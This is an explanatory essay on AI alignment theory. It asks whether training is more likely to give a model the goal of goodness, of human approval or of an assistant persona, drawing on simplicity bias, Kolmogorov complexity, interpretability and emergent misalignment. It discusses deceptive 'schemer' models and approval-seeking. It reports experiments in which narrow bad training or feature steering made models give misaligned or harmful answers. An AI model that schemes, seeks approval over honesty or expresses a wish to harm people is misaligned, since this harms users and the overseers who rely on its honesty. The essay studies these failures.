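If the architecture supplies the language, changing the architecture may change which behaviours are simple. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the *activation function*, the rule each unit applies to its total input before passing on the result. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

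Teney and colleagues used a computer to search for better activation functions, representing each one as a line through about 50 movable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the points fixed, and an outer loop moved the points to improve the network's performance on data it hadn't seen. To measure complexity independently, they changed the input along a straight line from one training example to another and added up how much the network's output rose and fell, a quantity called total variation.

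The search yielded little improvement in image classification. Starting from ReLU, it produced a function very similar to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When the network had to output the digit in the same images as a number instead of choosing among ten labels, the learned activation functions did clearly better than ReLU, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 collections of tabular data, such as spreadsheets with dates and categories, learned activation functions closed the usual performance gap between simple neural networks and decision trees.

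The result closest to value targets concerns *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happens to predict the right label. Teney and colleagues found that different activation functions could steer networks towards different image features. The choice between these features resembles the choice between colour and shape in Hubinger's classifier. Changing a basic component of a network can therefore affect which of several adequate cues it learns, although image features are very different from goodness and approval.

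Other parts of the design also affect a network's bias towards simplicity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a finding that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a stronger simplicity bias than LSTMs, an older architecture for text. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a study in which researchers constructed noisy datasets that transformers failed to learn because of this bias, and another in which specialised activation functions biased networks towards complexity.

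The optimiser adds its own bias. Mingard and colleagues treat random sampling as a good first approximation to training, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the accuracy of this approximation depends on the amount of data. They studied small image classifiers whose weights could take only two values, and estimated how well a typical network that fits the training images perfectly performs on new ones. With 30 handwritten digits to learn from, the typical network in their base design got 28.5% of new digits right, while networks trained by gradient descent got 58.7%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%.

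So gradient descent doesn't simply pick at random from the networks that fit the data. The gap generally shrank with more data, which Pakman and colleagues use to reconcile earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. Their networks were tiny by current standards, and they don't claim to model large-scale training. Still, a measure of simplicity based only on volume in parameter space leaves out the effect of gradient descent on what networks learn.

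### Small numbers or short programs?

Some critics accept that training has a bias but argue that gradient descent favours functions with a low *norm*, a measure of size, rather than functions with short descriptions. Solid theory supports this in simple cases. For example, when a straight boundary can separate two groups of points, gradient descent converges on the boundary with the widest margin, which is also a kind of minimum-norm solution.

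A function's norm and the length of its description are different measures of simplicity. A curve whose tiny wiggles follow the results of a million coin tosses has a low norm but a very long description, while a steep straight line has a high norm but can be described in a few characters. So if training favours low norms, showing that goodness has a shorter program than approval doesn't show that training favours goodness.

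Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a way to bring the two together, at least for the norm of a network's weights. Developers often use *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Musat studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of computation repeatedly and can in principle run any program, and he restricted their weights to a fixed grid of values. For such networks, the smallest weight norm that can compute a function f satisfies

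$$\min \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where θ stands for the weights, p for the type of norm and δ for the spacing of the grid. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

The proof shows that a network can store a program in the pattern of its zero and non-zero weights, at about log₂ K(f) bits per non-zero weight. It also shows that a list of the non-zero weights and their locations is enough to describe the network, so the list can't be shorter than the shortest program for the function, give or take a constant. For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives a minimum of roughly 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size.

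Musat's theorem shows that low norm and short description conflict less than they seem to, but it can't determine which value target is simplest because it describes only what happens in the limit. The constant in the invariance theorem becomes negligible as K(f) grows, so Musat's result holds for every reference machine. It is compatible with both the language in which approval was 20 bits shorter and the one in which goodness was 90 bits shorter.

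The theorem also concerns the best possible solution, and Musat notes that it does not cover training. He examined whether choosing the weights of very wide looped networks at random would favour short programs, and got a partly negative answer. If the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost none ever output anything. The simplicity of the lowest-norm network therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the networks one is likely to draw.

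### An answer for one set-up

Suppose somebody asks which value target is simplest for one particular training run, with its architecture, starting weights, optimiser and data all specified. They can't change any of these without misdescribing the run, and that could be enough to meet the second condition for being well-posed. Similarly, journey time depends on the vehicle but isn't subjective, so "which route is quicker?" can have an answer once you know that you're driving a lorry.

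A measure supplied by the network is less general because it depends on the network's design. Most simplicity arguments are about models that nobody has built yet, so they have to hold across all the designs that developers might plausibly use. This requires designs to agree, just as the earlier argument required languages to agree. The requirement is probably easier to meet for designs, because developers use a fairly small number of them and researchers can test them. In the Boolean experiments, for instance, ReLU networks had nearly the same prior as tanh networks with the narrowest spread of starting weights. But researchers have found agreement on broad trends, and a ten-bit difference between two goals might not hold under a different activation function.

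Fitting the measure to the set-up also makes it less useful as a premise. The best-fitting measure is the probability that this set-up will produce a model with target T. That probability is objective and directly relevant, but anyone who knew it would not need a simplicity argument. To support a forecast, people must be able to calculate the measure before they know the result of training, and experiments must show that training favours whatever scores low on it. Lempel-Ziv complexity and total variation meet the first requirement. The evidence for the second comes from whole functions, mostly in small networks, and none of these studies scored a value target.

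Most of them also start from a network with random parameters, which is the wrong starting point for an assistant. Post-training begins with a base model that, unlike a random network, already represents raters and good advice, so what matters is how much that model has to change. The change may be small. Urdshals and colleagues cite a finding that adjusting just 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to reach 90% of the full model's performance on a fine-tuning task. Musat mentions a related proposal from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, who would measure the length of programs that have access to all the information that already exists. Either approach would count only what the base model lacks when measuring a value target's complexity, so the result would depend on what the model had read in pretraining as well as on how its developers had built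 it.

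## Does it cost more to aim at one known concept than at another?

A pretrained model has already learned concepts such as mortgages, so post-training doesn't have to teach them again to make the model pursue goodness. The length of a complete description of goodness, which would include such concepts, therefore overstates how much post-training has to add. The same is true of approval.

*Conditional complexity* leaves out what is already known. For a reference machine U, a target T and a world model w, it is

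$$K_U(T \mid w) = \min\{|p| : U(p, w) = T\},$$

the length of the shortest program that outputs T when it can consult w for free. A lasagne recipe might fill a page, but "Grandma's, with less salt" is enough for somebody who already has Grandma's recipe.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that goals should be compared roughly by how hard they are to encode once a model has a good world model, because a model needs one to do well in training whichever goal it has. Their example is the goal of predicting the next piece of text. Predicting text well takes an enormous amount of knowledge, but they think that once a model has that knowledge, the goal of minimising its prediction error is almost trivial to encode.

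The remaining part is the *pointer cost*, which is how much more it takes to make the model pursue a concept it already has. Hubinger describes how a pointer might form. Early in training, a model playing a game might rely on a crude detector for gold coins. Later, its world model may represent what is rewarded in training better than the detector does. Gradient descent can then improve the score by building a circuit that uses this information to choose actions, and the circuit gradually replaces the detector.

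### How much could a pointer cost?

The first of Carlsmith's two rough estimates is of how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept at all. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them, or ten billion, for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. That is at most a million parameters per concept. A model with a one-parameter goal in place of honesty would therefore save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of its capacity.

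He considers this conservative, since an unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words. But the division gives an average, so a concept more complex than most could take more than a million parameters. It also assigns each parameter to a single concept, while a real network may use the same parameter for many. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the saving would be only a ten-thousandth of the model.

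A model may need parameters to represent a concept even if it has a different goal. One that aims at approval still has to understand honesty, because raters often reward it. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be the more complex concept, but a model that understands both wouldn't obviously need more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure, because training may be able to reuse most of the parameters that already represent each concept.

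Carlsmith's second estimate is of the pointer's size. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, that could become goals. You could label each with a different string of 50 bits, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. If the target has a roughly average label and each bit takes one parameter, pointing at the target takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest possible goal. Fifty parameters is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

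The number of concepts hardly affects the conclusion, since 19 bits would be enough to give every word in the dictionary its own concept. The assumption that the target's label is of average length matters more. An efficient code can give common concepts short labels and rare ones long labels, so the label for goodness could be 60 bits long even if the average were below 50. Carlsmith expects the details of the argument to be tricky and doesn't try to work them out. He was also comparing schemers with other models, and the gap between goodness and approval could be much smaller than 50 bits.

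### When fifty parameters matter

Whether a gap of 50 parameters is small depends on the *selection rule*, which is how a target's probability changes with the number of parameters it needs. Carlsmith finds it most compelling that simplicity helps by freeing parameters for other work. If so, a pointer that saves 50 parameters helps only as much as 50 spare parameters would help a trillion-parameter model, which is presumably almost not at all. Carlsmith guesses that a schemer would lose substantially more from the extra reasoning it has to do than it would gain from its simpler goal.

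The other common rule makes probability fall exponentially with length. If L(T) is the pointer cost of a target in bits, then

$$P(T) \propto 2^{-\beta L(T)},$$

where β measures how strongly training favours short pointers. The odds of approval against goodness are then

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(g)} = 2^{\beta\,[L(g) - L(a)]}.$$

When β is 1, each extra bit halves the probability. The table shows the effect for three gaps, converting at Carlsmith's rate of one parameter per bit.

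| Gap | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds if β = 1 | Odds if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1 in 500 billion | 4 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 |
| 10 bits | 1 in 100 billion | 1,024 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 50 bits | 1 in 20 billion | about 10¹⁵ to 1 | 32 to 1 |

If each extra bit halved a target's odds, the gap Carlsmith calls very small would make one target about 10¹⁵ times as likely as the other. He is aware that this rule would matter. He reads Hubinger as assuming that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and says he won't take this for granted.

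Hubinger expects gaps larger than the one in the first row of the table. Replying to a comment on his talk, he wrote that a difference of only one or two bits between deceptive and non-deceptive models would surprise him for almost any training set-up. In the talk, he described alignment as some number of bits "underwater". Ten bits would be fairly good news, he said, because developers might find a way to push training ten bits in the other direction, while 10,000 would be much worse.

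More questions about spreadsheets can't offset a ten-bit advantage, because the targets agree on the answers. But ten prompts like the bakery prompt would offset it if each independently doubled the odds of goodness. The advantage is therefore decisive only if training contains very few prompts on which the targets disagree.

Pessimists and optimists who base a confident forecast on a ten-bit gap need β to be close to 1. Critics who dismiss such a gap need β to be much smaller, or the benefit of spare parameters to be the only thing that matters. Neither side has shown that its rule holds for a pretrained model. Halving the probability for each extra bit is exactly right for the imaginary network with on/off parameters set by coin tosses, but fine-tuning doesn't set parameters that way. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues support an exponential upper bound on the probability of whole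 functions in random networks, but they don't establish a rule about pointers. Carlsmith's rule plausibly explains why simplicity would help, but he doesn't measure the effect.

Fine-tuning also changes the model in small steps from its starting point, so the target it reaches may depend more on which change improves the score fastest than on how many bits are needed to describe the finished model.

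If the halving rule does hold, every pointer to a target adds to its probability, not only the shortest. Hubinger compares a model that points at its goal to a believer who looks to the Bible for what to do. Two identical copies of the Bible would serve equally well, so training has more ways to produce such a believer. Similarly, a model might aim at approval through its concept of a satisfied reader or its concept of a high mark. If 1,024 different pointers of 30 bits each led to the same target, their combined probability would equal that of a single 20-bit pointer.

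### Are easily stored concepts easily pursued?

The claim that simpler concepts have shorter pointers requires an explanation of how a model finds concepts. Carlsmith considers a "database" in which concepts that take fewer parameters to store are also easier to look up. Pleasure might take 23 parameters and be entry number 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and is entry number 125,355. In binary, these entry numbers have 4 and 17 digits. Under the halving rule, the 13-bit difference would make pleasure about 8,000 times as likely a goal as wabi-sabi.

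Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on this picture, and points out that it doesn't yet explain why a concept that is simpler to store would also be simpler to aim at. A library could keep its thinnest books by the door, but if it shelves them by author, a thin book may end up at the far end. The most efficient arrangement would put the most borrowed books closest, however thick they are. Similarly, an efficient code gives short labels to the concepts a model uses most, which need not be the ones that take the fewest parameters to store.

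Frequent use during training might make a concept easier to pursue. Carlsmith suggests that "threat" seems simpler to people than "hydrogen" because threats mattered more in the environment in which humans evolved. He adds that if importance in training makes goals simpler, it would also simplify the goal developers intended, and reward itself. This effect doesn't produce an obvious ranking of goodness, approval and persona, since post-training involves all three.

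A network may not store concepts as numbered entries. It may instead represent each concept as a *direction*, a vector in its internal activations along which some attribute varies. If the activations at one layer consist of 10,000 numbers, writing down any direction to the same precision takes 10,000 numbers, whether it represents pleasure or wabi-sabi. Training the model to pursue one of these concepts could still be easier than training it to pursue the other, because one direction may already strongly affect what the model writes and only need strengthening. That wouldn't mean the concept is simpler to store.

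In a 2022 comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk argued that a model's goals would probably use the same internal concepts as its knowledge. A goal would then point to one concept, or to a weighted combination of several, and would be very simple to specify. For a goal like satisfying human preferences, Hubinger and colleagues think that pointing to the preferences is simpler than describing them in full, but that it could still take many bits to specify where they are in the world model.

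Part of the difficulty is pointing at exactly the right thing. Hubinger gives the example of a model learning whose wishes to follow. It might learn to do whatever is stored on a particular computer, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. These targets give the same results until Bob changes chairs. Hubinger also mentions a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which works well unless that thing is a human.

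Even the goal of predicting text has to be specified. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model needs some rule, which they call a "camera", for how the world produces the text it has to predict. One example is whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Many such rules fit the training text but differ elsewhere, and the model has to contain enough information to pick one. Carlsmith says he is confused about why Hubinger considers prediction error an importantly simpler goal than the reward from a training episode.

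A wrong pointer lowers the score only on prompts that expose the mistake. Hubinger assumes that training eventually includes all the prompts needed to expose such mistakes. Real training may not, and then a simple, vague pointer is good enough. For example, a model might point at "answers that people like" if its training never requires it to distinguish a rater who checks the bakery's rent from one who doesn't. How complex a pointer to approval must be therefore depends on how precisely training requires the model to aim at it.

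The answer also depends on what the model has stored. A learner compressed into the shortest possible program might contain little more than the laws of physics and derive what honesty is whenever the question came up, so it would have no stored concept of honesty to point at. Language models seem to be different. Carlsmith cites the apparent ability of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to represent honesty, helpfulness and reward. This makes simple pointers to roughly the right concepts plausible, but a model that can discuss honesty well may not have a concept that matches the intended target in every case.

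### When the model's concepts change

Unlike Python, a network's learned code changes during training. A concept that the network once had to build from several others can get its own representation, and a broad concept can split into narrower ones. The conditional complexity of a fixed target can therefore rise or fall.

Suppose that a model in training has a single concept for "people like this answer", with a 12-bit label. It has no such concept for a good answer, so it has to combine honesty, kindness, competence and prudence, at 12 bits each. Approval therefore takes 36 fewer bits to specify than goodness. Later, the model forms a single concept of a good answer, also with a 12-bit label. By then it has also learned to distinguish what raters like from what users and experts like, so pointing at the raters takes 6 more bits. Goodness now takes 6 fewer bits than approval. Under the halving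 rule, the odds were about 69 billion to one in favour of approval at first, and are now 64 to one in favour of goodness.

Anyone who says that goodness is the simpler target for this model has to specify the stage of training they mean. The model might keep the first target that earns a high score, because gradient descent doesn't favour switching to another target with the same score. In that case, the simplicity ranking when the model acquires the target matters most. If training instead keeps favouring shorter pointers after the score stops improving, the later ranking matters more.

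Carlsmith describes a strange consequence of the second possibility. If training selects very strongly for simple goals and the path it takes makes no difference, it should produce the simplest long-term goal, even if that goal has nothing to do with the training. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored.

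The target a model has already acquired could also affect the ranking. A model that aims at approval gets a lot of practice at predicting raters, which might make its concept of their approval more precise and easier to use. Approval could then be the easiest target to aim at late in training because the model already aims at it. A ranking can therefore support a forecast of which target a model will acquire only if it is measured before the model acquires one.

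### What is left of the encoding objection?

Conditioning on the world model doesn't by itself remove the arbitrary choice of language. K(T | w) is still defined relative to a reference machine U, so the constant c from the invariance theorem still applies. Leaving out information already in the world model makes the descriptions shorter and may also shrink the differences between their lengths, so a change of machine could reverse the ranking more easily than it could without conditioning.

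To avoid this, the measure has to count something in the network, such as how many parameters fine-tuning needs to change. It could also count how far the parameters have to move or how many training steps the change takes, and these measures might rank targets differently. A target that needs one large adjustment might look simpler by the number of parameters changed but more complex by the distance they move. Carlsmith's exchange rate of one parameter per bit is also a convention, since four 16-bit parameters can hold a 50-bit pointer.

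These choices are less arbitrary than the choice between two programming languages, because one measure may predict the results of training better than another. The same is true of the strength of the bias, β, and of the point in training at which to compare the targets. For these, the encoding objection only means that nobody knows the right values yet, as long as the measure isn't just another name for the probability of each target.

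No method of counting parameters can settle which of the model's concepts is goodness. The model may have one concept of what thoughtful people call good, another of what its developers call good, and a third of how an exceptionally decent person would act. Pointing to each could take a different number of parameters, and the third might be hard to tell apart from the model's concept of the assistant.

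## Are goodness, approval and persona separate things inside a model?

Asking which of three targets is simplest assumes that goodness, approval and the assistant persona are separate things inside the model. They may overlap, because developers want the assistant character to be good and to please the people it helps. If a model represents the assistant mainly through its ideas of goodness and of pleasing people, a pointer to one target may also point to the others.

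Two attributes are *entangled* when they don't vary or act independently. Goodness, approval and persona could be entangled in the training data, in their definitions, or in the model's internal mechanisms, and each kind of entanglement has different consequences for the question of which value target is simplest.

### Data, definitions and machinery

Targets are entangled in the data if they usually favour the same answers, as they do for the spreadsheet formula. This can't make the simplicity question ill-posed, because the simplicity argument assumes that the targets overlap. Height and shoe size are correlated too, but they are still different quantities. The overlap only makes the question hard to answer, because few prompts reveal which target a model has.

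Overlapping definitions are a more serious problem. If the assistant is defined as a character who is good and wants to please, then goodness is part of the persona, and it is simpler in the way that a wheel is simpler than a bicycle. This doesn't help predict which one training will produce, because a model that learns the persona has to learn goodness too, just as a factory that makes bicycles needs wheels. The comparison is ill-posed because its answer is irrelevant to what training produces. The answer may also depend on an arbitrary choice, since one developer could define the assistant as good and another only as polite and competent.

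The definitions may overlap only partly. A character who wants both to do good and to please people has to compromise over the bakery plan, while one who cares only about goodness doesn't. The two targets then still call for different behaviour, so we can compare them.

Finally, two targets share machinery if the same parts of the network make the model pursue both. If a single mechanism made the model pursue goodness, approval and its persona, there would be no fact about which one was its target, and the question of which is simplest would have no answer for that model. If the targets shared most but not all of their machinery, the answer would depend on the parts they didn't share.

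### How overlap shrinks the comparison

The *chain rule* for Kolmogorov complexity shows what happens when descriptions overlap. Let K(a, g) be the length of the shortest program that outputs both approval and goodness. Then, apart from a small correction,

$$K(a, g) = K(a) + K(g \mid a).$$

In other words, you can describe approval first and then add whatever goodness needs beyond that. You could equally well describe goodness first, which gives K(g) + K(a | g). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

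$$K(g) - K(a) = K(g \mid a) - K(a \mid g).$$

When we compare the description lengths of two targets, the part they share cancels. In the invented Language A, goodness took 120 bits and approval took 100. Suppose 95 of those bits are shared, perhaps because describing either target requires a model of what people want from an answer. That leaves 25 bits specific to goodness and 5 specific to approval. The difference is still 20 bits, but it now depends only on the 30 bits that aren't shared.

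Greater overlap also limits the gap in length. If describing goodness takes only 4 more bits once approval has been described, its description can't be more than about 4 bits longer than approval's. The correction to the chain rule grows roughly with the logarithm of the lengths, and could be several bits for descriptions of about 100 bits. The correction could therefore be as large as the gap, even if the programming language stays the same.

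The chain rule also keeps descriptions of combined targets short. With 95 shared bits, describing goodness and approval together takes 125 bits, compared with 220 to describe them separately. If the assistant is a character who wants both, and 5 more bits specify how it trades them off, describing the persona takes 130 bits.

If you can read goodness (g) directly from the description of the persona (p), K(g | p) is close to zero, so goodness can't be much more complex than the persona, whatever the network is like. This would follow from how somebody defined the assistant and would not depend on any property of neural networks. The same rule holds when the model's existing knowledge doesn't count toward complexity. In that case, though, the model may already have a concept of the assistant, and picking out its goodness may take a few extra bits, so the persona could be a slightly simpler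 target.

Researchers can't compute these overlaps for a real model, but they can look for directions in its activations that correspond to different attributes and test whether changing one affects the others.

### Finding a direction and removing it

To find a direction for morality, researchers can give the model many descriptions of good deeds and many descriptions of bad ones. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other:

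$$w = \text{mean}(h_{\text{good}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{bad}}),$$

where h stands for the activations at one layer. The result, w, is a direction along which good deeds tend to lie at one end and bad deeds at the other. The method is crude, because w picks up every systematic difference between the groups. If all the good deeds happened to be in longer sentences, w would partly measure length.

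Researchers use such a direction in several ways. *Projecting* a new sentence onto it gives a score for how far along the direction the sentence lies. *Steering* adds some multiple of w to the activations while the model is writing. *Ablation* removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction. If u is w scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), ablation changes them to (0, 4). A stronger version subtracts the part along u twice, giving (−3, 4), which reverses the attribute instead of erasing it.

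If two attributes use separate machinery, ablating one should not affect the other. If ablating one always damages the other, they may share some machinery, although the ablated direction might also have been a poor match for the attribute.

### When moral value leaks into grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used these methods to test whether language models confuse different kinds of good. They started with 17 sentences describing actions that ranged from very moral, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, to very immoral, such as selling fake cancer drugs. They wrote four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68. In a second set of 68, the four versions mentioned background objects of different prices. For instance, the nurse at the kidney donation wore a watch worth $25 in one version and $7,500 in another.

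People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only .05 between their average ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, the correlation was .46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

The model's moral ratings followed people's moral ratings almost perfectly (.97) and did not vary with grammar, but its grammar ratings followed both grammar and morality. Similarly, Qwen2.5 7B's estimates of an object's value followed the morality of the action (.73) much more closely than the object's price.

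Cho and colleagues still found a correlation of .40 between the model's moral and grammatical ratings when they used sentences that were about equally surprising to the model at each level of grammar. They ran this test because bad grammar and cruelty might both be unusual in the training text, so the model could have been responding to how surprising a sentence was. The limited capacity of small models isn't an obvious explanation either, since the number of parameters didn't predict the effect.

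The researchers then applied the stronger form of ablation to the direction for morality. In some of the middle layers, this made Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings agree better with people's. The correlation between its price estimates and real prices rose from .20 to .55 at the best layer. So the model had usable information about grammar and price, but moral information had been interfering with it. This points to partial overlap, which would make it harder to compare the simplicity of these kinds of value but would not make the comparison ill-posed.

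The effect isn't universal. None of the closed models tested, which came from companies including OpenAI and Google, mixed up morality and grammar in their ratings, and neither did some open models. Morality did affect the price estimates of a few of the smaller closed models, including GPT-5.4 nano, where the correlation was .46. The researchers found similar overlap in the activations of three open models, both before and after post-training. They suspect the overlap comes from pretraining text, where "good" describes deeds, meals and sentences alike.

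Grammar and price are poor stand-ins for approval and persona. Cho and colleagues also asked models to rate sentences, so they measured what the models represented, not what the models were aiming at. The one-way influence they found is still a good reason to test for entanglement in both directions. If goodness affected a model's concept of approval in the same way, a test that looked only for the effect of approval on goodness would miss it.

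### Are values just traits of a character?

The *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues gives a more basic reason to doubt whether the persona should count as a third candidate. In their account, post-training selects and refines one of the base model's many characters, the Assistant, and this character's traits, including its values, largely determine how the finished system behaves.

On this view, goodness and wanting approval are both traits that the Assistant persona might have. Asking whether training will produce goodness or the persona therefore compares a trait with a character that might have it. It makes more sense to compare whole characters, such as an Assistant who cares about the bakery owner and one who mainly wants the owner's approval.

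The theory suggests an explanation for *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. In the best-known example, a model trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that training raises the probability of whatever character would have given the trained answers, and someone who slips a vulnerability into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious. A sceptic could reply that careless programmers write most insecure code, so the theory might have predicted a model that was merely sloppy. The theory would be more convincing if people used it to make predictions that could easily turn out wrong.

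The evidence from inside models is harder to explain in either direction. Some of it comes from *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after post-training, which suggests the model keeps most of its concepts. Marks and colleagues also cite a study that found features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features were active when people in the pretraining text showed those traits, and adding them to the activations made the Assistant show them too.

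A small case study in *Circuits Updates* (2025), which Anthropic describes as preliminary, shows how much a character can affect a model's answer. Claude Haiku 3.5 normally answers correctly when asked for the square root of 27. When researchers told it that it was a preschool student, it replied that this sounded like a big maths problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks. They also found a feature that was active when a child was speaking, and strengthening it was enough to make the model say it was five years old.

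Marks and colleagues don't claim the persona selection model is complete. They warn of a *streetlight effect*, in which researchers find mostly reused features because these are easier to interpret than new ones. Some features appear only after post-training, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues don't know whether these features extend the Assistant character or do something else.

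They also describe an experiment that challenges the idea that all of a system's preferences belong to the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to toss a coin. Heads meant the model would have to solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions, the base model usually gave each outcome about a 50% chance. The Assistant's preferences may have leaked into text by other speakers, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

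A model's pursuit of approval could also come from outside any character it plays. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character holds the user's attention, even if none of those characters wants that attention. The aim of engagement would then belong to the mechanism and could conflict with the character's own values, so approval and persona would again be competing targets.

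Part of the case for the persona selection model is an argument from inductive bias. Marks and colleagues think that training probably tends to adapt characters the network can already simulate, because this is an easy way to fit the post-training data. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms. Even if they are right that training reuses existing characters, the easiest one to adapt could be a good character or an obliging one.

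### Evidence for persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the features of OpenAI models before and after training on bad behaviour made them emergently misaligned. They found several features for "misaligned personas", and the one they named the toxic persona feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. Marks and colleagues report that this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour, which would be surprising if the earlier training had created a misaligned character from scratch.

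Marks and colleagues also summarise another 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, who extracted *persona vectors* for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The same vectors were involved in character changes caused by prompts and by training. The vector for sycophancy fits the idea that wanting approval is one trait among many. Chen and colleagues could also break the vector for evil down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, among others, which suggests that what looks like one trait may be several.

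*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) extended this work to four open models. Training on bad behaviour strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. By steering individual features, the researchers could make well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

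Goodness and the persona therefore seem to decline together when training makes a model behave badly. They could share the same mechanisms, or the training could have damaged two separate things at once.

*The Assistant Axis* comes closer to testing the connection, because it changes the persona directly. It records the average activations of three open models as they play up to 275 roles, from reviewers and tutors to ghosts and pirates, then subtracts the average over all the roles from the activations of the default assistant. Steering along the resulting direction towards the assistant made the models more helpful and less harmful. Keeping the activations within their normal range along this direction also reduced harmful answers without making the models less capable.

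Even a base model has much the same direction, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. On this evidence, resembling the assistant and behaving well overlap substantially. The overlap seems to vary between models. The traits closest to the default assistant included "calm" and "methodical" in Gemma 2, "earnest" and "meticulous" in Qwen 3, and "diplomatic" and "supportive" in Llama 3.3. A diplomatic, supportive assistant might lie closer to approval than a meticulous one, but nobody measured this.

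The researchers didn't try to remove a model's goodness while keeping the model recognisably the assistant, so their results can't show whether goodness and the assistant persona have separable parts.

### Is misalignment a single thing?

If goodness is one thing inside a model, we might expect different ways of making the model bad to push it in the same direction. Earlier work suggested that they do, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends on the training data.

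Researchers trained copies of the same model on different kinds of bad behaviour and extracted a misalignment direction from each copy. They compared the directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the open model Olmo, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of about .77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of about −.04.

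Format may explain much of the difference. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, its direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only .46 to the direction from the original advice. The original direction was closer (.80) to one from a dataset of unpopular tastes in things like music, which was in an ordinary chat format. Training on code also caused much less misalignment than training on the same content as advice or chat, with an average drop of 52.5%. A direction that seems to represent badness may therefore partly encode the chat format.

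Ablating a misalignment direction found in one copy of a model can make another copy more misaligned. A copy of Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 4.48% of test questions. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.28%.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads unevenly, whereas you might expect it to spread evenly if training switched the model to a villain persona. They collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's activations for each prompt were from its average activations for the training data. When they scored the model's answers after training, answers to more distant prompts tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −.73 across 12 combinations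 of model and dataset.

Models that were only told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −.75 for four models trained on insecure code and −.08 for the same models with an evil instruction. It was +.43 when the models saw eight examples of evil answers instead. Li and colleagues conclude that emergently misaligned models have not adopted a general evil persona.

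These results are good evidence against a single switch that makes a model evil everywhere, but weaker evidence against persona explanations in general. The researchers measured distance from the insecure-code data. The prompted models had never trained on that data, so there was no particular reason for their behaviour to depend on that distance, whatever characters they were playing. Training could still have given the Assistant a malicious character in situations that resemble the training data and a milder one elsewhere.

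The correlations are also a little less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer with the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. The scoring model's ratings agreed only moderately with people's ratings (.60). In the three datasets of bad advice, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer.

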